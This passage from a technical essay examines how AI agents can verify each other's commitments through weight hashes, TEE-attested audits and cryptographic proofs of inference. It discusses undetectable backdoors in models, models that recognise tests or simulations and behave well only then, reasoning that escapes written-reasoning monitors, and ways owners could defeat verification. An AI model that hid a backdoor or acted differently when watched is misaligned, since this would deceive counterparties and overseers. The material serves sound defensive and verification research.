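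Their second construction stays hidden even when someone inspects the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method of training a network with one hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random, and training doesn't change them. The maker runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights so that they contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from normally drawn ones, even with the training data, unless it can solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. They describe a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out this backdoor's secret and use it.

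The proofs concern models that sort inputs into two classes. Training a large language model adjusts all of its many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive such training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a language model from someone with its weights. The first construction is more general, and it can survive further training because the maker can build the network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

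A is in a worse position than the bank. If B's developer trained the model and keeps it private, A has only a hash and perhaps the chance to ask the model some questions. The hash prevents B's owner from swapping the model after the tests, but the tested model may already contain a backdoor. The result of Duclaux and colleagues described earlier implies that testing alone cannot sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every player can submit a backdoored model that passes the tests.

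A can reduce the risk by accepting only models from makers with no interest in the deal. If B uses an open-weight model that another company published a year ago, B's owner is unlikely to know of a backdoor in it, and A can use the weight hash to confirm that B hasn't altered the model, which may be the most useful role of a weight hash for A.

When B needs a model of its own, the developers could instead prove that they followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which could come from the customer or from several independent servers. A TEE could attest to the training run, but A would still have to judge whether the agreed data and procedure were sound. Another defence is to add random noise to each input, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input, but a maker who knows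 how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

### How far researchers can read a model

If A could read a model the way a developer reads code, A would need fewer tests. Interpretability research tries to make this possible, but the field has become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to working on specific safety problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

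Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand how models work, and that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitors but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

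Lindsey gives one reason for urgency that also affects A. People often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could recognise a test, or decide to break a promise, without leaving any sign in its text.

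Interpretability is also better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If an auditor finds a pattern of deception in B's model, A has a good reason to refuse the deal, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that B is safe.

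### Attesting to test results

Even limited tests are more useful to A if it can be sure that someone ran them on B's model and reported the results honestly. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the tests inside a TEE. The model's developer and the auditor each check a quote from the TEE. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test questions. Neither can read what the other sent. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the weights and the test to the score.

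Later, when someone uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights have the audited hash. With each answer, it provides a quote covering the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A could therefore confirm that a particular offer came from the model that passed the audit. A TEE can also quantise the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and quantised files, though this doesn't show that the two versions behave alike.

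The prototype used a small quantised model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with a less compressed version on an ordinary GPU, using 500 questions from each of three tests:

| | In the enclave | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Correct answers in a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
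| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times the usual price, mostly because it ran the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to cost as little as five times the usual price. The test also used only 500 questions. Even if the model had given no toxic answers, the result would only have put an upper bound of about 0.6 per cent on the rate of toxic answers.

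Duddu, Jarvinen, Gunn and Asokan proposed a similar idea in 2024, called verifiable property cards, which give evidence of properties such as a model's accuracy. In the procedure Jin and colleagues outline, a public test program runs in a TEE on public data and can also take a secret input, such as a private model. The quote covers the program, the data and the result, so A can check them without seeing the model. To help A, the quote must also cover the weight hash, or the card could describe a different model from the one B uses. Jin and colleagues consider this approach efficient compared with zero-knowledge proofs, whose overhead they call prohibitive.

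An attested record can also cover a single decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes one designed for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. Software first removes invisible text and flags possible hidden instructions. The record links hashes of the original application and the cleaned text to the model, the scoring rules, the time and the result. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the approved model and rules without showing either to the applicant. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so the auditor would have to repeat it to confirm that it removed nothing important.

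### Exact match, proof and simulation with a model inside

Programs can respond to one another's code by matching it exactly, proving things about it or simulating it. These methods work less well when a language model makes the decisions.

A can still easily check whether B has the same weights by comparing hashes, but two agents with the same weights can make different moves. B's owner could run A's own model and prompt it to defect, and a check of the weights alone would pass. A therefore also has to compare the prompt, the memory and the rest of the software. Even if all of these match, random sampling can lead the two copies to choose different moves. If each independently cooperates 90 per cent of the time, exactly one of them defects in 18 per cent of games. Giving both copies the same random number would help, as long as they also read the same text and do their arithmetic in the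 same order.

We cannot yet prove what the model will do. The DUPOC program described earlier needs a short proof that its counterpart will cooperate, and nobody knows how to produce one for a model with billions of weights. For a single known input, though, running the model is a kind of proof, as Duclaux and colleagues remark about simulation in general. The next section covers whether B can prove to A that it ran the model correctly.

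Simulation works better for models than the other approaches do. Random variation does little harm, because Oesterheld's simulating program already allows for counterparts that choose at random. But to simulate B, A needs a copy with B's weights, prompt and memory, which B's owner may want to keep secret. B's TEE could run the simulation for A, but the model might recognise that it was being simulated and behave well only then.

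Simulation also multiplies the cost. A chain of 20 runs, the average in the earlier example of Oesterheld's program, uses 200,000 tokens if each run uses 10,000. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues report for their small model, this would cost $0.24 on an ordinary GPU, which is affordable for most deals, and $11.60 in the enclave, which is affordable only for larger ones.

### Moving the promise out of the model

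People who favour attested commitments have a good reply to most of these problems, which is that B's promise doesn't have to depend on the model. A short attested program can surround the model and carry out the promise itself, much as the guardrail program of Jin and colleagues surrounds an agent.

In the dataset sale, this program could complete the deal or erase it, as in the scheme of Stephenson and colleagues, but the model would only advise. The program would show the model the sample and accept only a refusal or a price in whole dollars up to $500. It would then either exchange the payment for the dataset or erase the sample and everything the model stored while reading it. A's developer can read this program, or prove that it always does one of these two things. Even if the model is badly trained, has a backdoor or follows hidden instructions, it cannot keep the sample or spend more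 than $500.

A then doesn't need the weight hash to trust this promise, and B's owner can update the model at any time. The model reads the sample, so it still has to run inside a TEE, which means A needs quotes for the machine and for the software that runs the model.

The program must also limit what the model can reveal through its answers. Each answer is either a refusal or a whole-dollar price from $0 to $500, which gives 502 possibilities and can carry about 9 bits of information. If B's owner sees 30 answers, a model with a backdoor could use them to leak about 269 bits, enough for a 256-bit private key from the dataset. The owner should therefore see only the final result.

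A similar program can stop A from showing only a few excellent records from a poor dataset. A could give the program the whole dataset before the talks and let it choose the sample at random.

This approach works for promises that a program can check, such as erasing a file, paying by a certain date or staying within a budget. It doesn't work for a promise to give honest advice, because no short program can detect a breach. For such promises, A still has to rely on the model's identity and on tests of how it behaves. The surrounding program also can't stop two sellers' models from colluding through prices that each program allows.

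## Hardware attestation compared with proofs of inference

A short program can limit what B's model does, but A still relies on a chip maker for evidence that the program and the model ran as published. Some cryptographers want to replace that evidence with a proof of inference, which is cryptographic evidence that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) favours such proofs because they rest on cryptographic assumptions, not on trust in a chip vendor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that anyone can check a proof at any later time without the weights.

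A proof of inference would remove the weakness behind forged quotes, because it needs no signature from a chip. Some proof systems have a similar weakness, because their public parameters come from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Solberg's system, Sable, and Anthropic's FlashProve avoid this by building their commitments from hash functions.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives an everyday reason to want proofs of inference. A routing service may secretly send a user's question to a cheaper model, and the user can't reliably tell from the answer.

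### From a model to a short proof

Suppose B's model reads A's offer and replies "accept". To prove that the published model wrote this reply, B needs four steps:

1. **Commit to the weights.** B's developer arranges the weights in a tree of hashes and publishes the top hash. The developer can't change the weights afterwards, but B can prove facts about them without sending A the whole file.
2. **Run the model.** B records every intermediate value. Sable and FlashProve run the model in whole numbers to avoid the rounding differences described earlier.
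3. **Turn the run into equations.** Each multiplication or addition becomes an equation between recorded values.
4. **Prove that the equations hold.** B produces a file that A can check with much less work than running the model.

The last step often uses the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of products, such as

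2×5 + 3×1 + 4×2 + 1×6 = 27.

To prove the total, B pairs the first two products with the last two and draws a straight line between each pair of matching numbers. The line from 2 to 4 is 2 + 2X, for example, and the line from 5 to 2 is 5 − 3X. Setting X to 0 gives the first half of the sum, and setting it to 1 gives the second half. B sends A the formula

g(X) = (2 + 2X)(5 − 3X) + (3 − 2X)(1 + 5X) = 13 + 17X − 16X².

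A checks that g(0) + g(1) = 13 + 14 = 27. A then picks a random value for X, say 3, and B must show that the two products add up to g(3), which is −80. They do, since 8×(−4) + (−3)×16 = −80. This round has reduced a claim about four products to a claim about two. Each further round halves the number, so a sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds.

If B had claimed a total of 28, B would have had to send a different formula. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of X, and in Sable the random value comes from about 2^124 possibilities. A false total therefore almost certainly leads to another false claim in the next round. In the last round, A needs only one combination of the weights, and B proves that combination from the commitment.

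A doesn't have to be online, because B can compute the "random" values by hashing its own earlier messages. The finished proof is then a file that anyone can check. A zero-knowledge version also hides the weights and other private values.

### Where the cost arises

Models also use operations that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, square roots and rounding. For these, the prover uses a table of all valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair in the run appears in it. Sable needs about 108 billion table lookups to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 26 million per token.

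Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the step requiring the most computation depends on the proof system and the input length, so it is not always the lookups. The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values and do arithmetic modulo a large prime, which AI chips were not designed to do. Memory can run out before speed becomes a problem. For 16,384 tokens, Sable's record has about 600 billion values, too many for the computer's memory, so the program recomputes parts of the run as needed.

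Storing the weights less precisely lets a model run with fewer resources but hardly speeds up proving its inference. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights reduced the proving time for the smallest GPT-2 model only from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds.

### Provers since 2024

In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in just over 13 minutes. Many later systems worked with much smaller models. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds for GPT-2 (about 120 million parameters), and *Jolt Atlas* (2026) took 14 seconds on a laptop for a 250,000-parameter model. In April 2026, Bicakci called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive.

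Several systems have since proved models of that size or larger. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
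| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB |

DeepProve ran on ordinary processors and the others on a single GPU each. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Attestable's system is limited to 16,000 tokens for now, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

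These systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's most likely next word after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as complete, so in a negotiation B's owner could cut "I accept if the price is below $400" to "I accept".

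Sable covers the whole reply, including where the reply stops and any random choices, which depend on a number that A supplies. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for open-weight models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, though one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches.

A proof also applies only to the whole-number version of the model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An auditor who tested the original would have to test the whole-number version as well.

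### The time to answer and the time to prove

In Solberg's main test, the model read a 4,080-token prompt and wrote 16 tokens. It wrote the first token in 1.30 seconds and the other 15 in 0.037 seconds each, finishing in 1.86 seconds. The proof took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long. It cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

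The ratio depends on how much text the model generates. The model processes a prompt all at once but generates its answer one token at a time, whereas Sable's proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. If the model generated 512 of the 4,096 tokens, the answer would take about 20 seconds and the proof would still take about 92, less than five times as long. A busy server uses less GPU time per request because it handles many requests together. With 32 at once, Solberg's server needed about 2.4 seconds of GPU time per request for slightly longer conversations, so a proof would use almost 40 times as much.

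If B proved each of ten replies in a negotiation, the proofs would take about 15 minutes and cost 64 cents, which is acceptable for a large sale but not for a stream of small ones. B could prove only the final acceptance, or commit to its replies and prove one only if A disputes it. Splitting the work among machines would also shorten the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes, which lets machines work in parallel but doesn't reduce the total work much.

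### Checks by someone who has the weights

Methods that need less computation give up some certainty or require trust in another party. Several rely on a checker who has the same weights as B and can process B's finished reply in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it.

With TOPLOC, B's server records a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity as the model writes its reply. The checker recomputes that activity and compares it with the fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences. DiFR can work from the reply alone. Both sides use the same random seed, and the checker measures how far each token departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

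SVIP lets a client check which model a server ran without having the model's weights. Someone trains a small network to perform an extra task using the model's internal activity. The server sends a compressed form of that activity with each reply, and the client tests whether it gives the right result on the extra task. The client must trust whoever trained the small network and protect the secret that keeps the server from faking the result.

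The client can also test for a substituted model without the server's help by sending the same prompts to the server and to a trusted copy of the right model, then comparing the answers statistically. But B's owner could recognise the test prompts and use the right model only for those.

All these methods need a threshold, and a stricter one catches more substitutions but also rejects more honest replies. Suppose numerical noise changes the most likely token at 1 per cent of positions when A reruns an honest server's work. A close variant of the model might change it at 13.7 per cent, the difference Solberg measured between the original and whole-number versions. In a reply of 300 tokens, A would expect about 3 mismatches from the right model and 41 from the variant. If A rejects replies with 12 or more mismatches, and mismatches are independent, it would reject fewer than one honest reply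 in 10,000 and accept fewer than one in a million from the variant.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the variant wrote only 30 of the 300 tokens, A would expect about 7 mismatches and would usually accept the reply. B's owner may need to change only one word, from "decline" to "accept". A check that measures how unlikely each token was could catch this if "decline" was much more likely than "accept" under the model, but not if the two were almost equally likely. These methods are therefore better at showing that a service generally runs the advertised model than at verifying a single decision.

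*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) combines noisy fingerprints with a method that already hides the client's input from the server. The combined method was 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its guarantees are weaker.

### Random checks and penalties

Another option is to rerun only some of B's replies and take a deposit from B's owner if one is false. Let q be the chance of a check, g the gain from a false reply that goes unnoticed, and F the deposit. Cheating doesn't pay when

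(1 − q)g ≤ qF, which is the same as q ≥ g / (g + F).

If a false reply is worth $20 and the deposit is $980, A needs to check only 2 per cent of replies. But if one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, an honest owner loses about 2 cents per reply on average. The method also fails if a single false reply is worth far more than expected.

Several servers can instead run the same model and settle disagreements through a referee. Each server commits to its intermediate results, and two that disagree narrow the dispute down to the first step where their results differ. The referee then recomputes only that step. Finding it among a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes one such system, Verde, which needs only one honest server. The servers also have to do their arithmetic in exactly the same way, or honest ones would disagree.

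Random checks can also reduce the computation that proofs require. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the server first commits to its work and then proves only a random selection of layers, which made a model with 70 billion parameters feasible. If B proves 8 of a model's 80 layers, A is certain to detect the change if B altered every layer, but has only a 10 per cent chance if B altered one. A should supply the randomness after B has committed, because otherwise B could retry until the selection missed the altered layer.

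*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by having the prover reveal only the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The proof was larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, and it shows the client the weights along each chosen path.

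### What a TEE protects that a proof does not

A proof can hide B's weights from A, but it doesn't hide A's sample from B's owner. The machine that runs the model and writes the proof has to read the sample, and the owner can copy it. A proof also can't show that B erased the sample, because it shows only that an output follows from certain inputs. A proof of inference therefore could not replace the TEE in the dataset sale, even if producing it took no time or compute.

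Cryptographers have other methods for computing on data that the server can't read, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which makes them too slow for interactive use of large models.

A TEE usually adds far less overhead than a proof of inference. On a GPU with a confidential mode, much of the extra work is encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, while the model's own calculations run much as usual. The agent that Jin and colleagues tested slowed down by less than half. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had much higher overhead, mostly because it had no GPU. Forough and colleagues still list the performance of GPU TEEs with large models as an open problem.

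| Method | What A has to trust | Extra cost | Secrecy | If it fails | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | Often a fraction of the running time | Hides weights and inputs from the operator | False quotes and leaked secrets | The whole agent |
| Full proof | Cryptography and the checking software | About 40 to 95 times the computation on a busy server | Can hide weights from A, but the operator sees A's input | False replies pass | One model call or reply |
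| Sampled proof | The same, and a fair random choice | Less than a full proof | May reveal some weights to A | Small changes pass | One model call |
| TOPLOC or DiFR | A checker with the weights | About one fast pass per check | Operator and checker see the input | Small changes pass | One model call |
| SVIP | Whoever trained the small network | Small | Weights stay with the server, which sees the input | The server imitates the right model | One model call |
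| Random reruns | An honest checker and a sufficient deposit | The share of replies rerun | Operator and checker see the input | A very profitable lie still pays | Any repeatable computation |
| Substitution test | A trusted copy of the model | Many test prompts | The operator sees the prompts | The owner treats tests differently | The service's usual behaviour |

A broken TEE does more lasting damage than a broken proof system, because nobody can make a leaked dataset secret again. If someone finds a flaw in a proof system, its developers can fix the software, and B can prove its old replies again, provided it has kept the inputs.

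Such flaws are a real danger because a proof uses remainders, and two different numbers can have the same remainder. For example, 3 and 10 both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A prover could exploit this to change a calculation unless the system also proves that every number stays within a safe range. Solberg tried two forgeries of this kind, one of which changed every token that a small test model generated. Sable rejected both, but would have accepted them if its limits had been slightly looser. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in the proof assistant Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

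### Using both

The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because a TEE can protect secrets while a proof verifies results. B's whole agent could run in a TEE and also prove its model's final decision. If someone then broke the TEE, they could read A's sample but could not pass off another model's answer as the published model's.

Proving every call would still be expensive, so A could ask for proofs at random. dcolley sketches a design that combines TEEs, outside challengers and occasional zero-knowledge proofs. If a proof costs 50 times as much as a model call, proving one call in 100 would add about 50 per cent to the total cost. An owner who had broken the TEE and ran a substitute model on every call would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about 300 calls. The owner must not know in advance which calls A will pick, so B has to run the provable version of the model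 all the time. Solberg's provable version generates text about as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single user, and at 79 per cent of its speed for 32 users.

An auditor could also check Sable's large proofs for A and sign a short statement of the result. A would then have to trust the auditor, but would not need to download 135 MiB per reply. For grant applications, Bicakci suggests running the language model in a TEE and using slower methods of encrypted computation only for small, sensitive steps such as adding up scores.

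A proof of the model's answer doesn't show that the program B runs around the model passed the answer on unchanged or paid the agreed price. General-purpose proof systems can also cover that program, which is tiny compared with the model. But like an attestation quote, such a proof would not show that the program's inputs were true.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

A flawless proof would show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but A would still not know how the model will behave next time. A weight hash has the same limitation.

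The proof also doesn't cover anything else B's owner did. The owner could run the model with twenty different system prompts and prove only the reply that suited them. Sable uses a random number from A, which prevents the owner from choosing among random samples but not among prompts. A could require B to commit to its prompt before A sends the number. Even then, the owner could give A's sample to a second model on another machine, and the first model's proof would still be valid.

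The same gap affects the use of proofs to enforce limits on AI development. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI progress, but a data centre could prove that an approved model wrote every reply the centre sent while other machines in the same building trained a forbidden one. To rule that out, inspectors would also need to account for every chip in the building and what it was doing.
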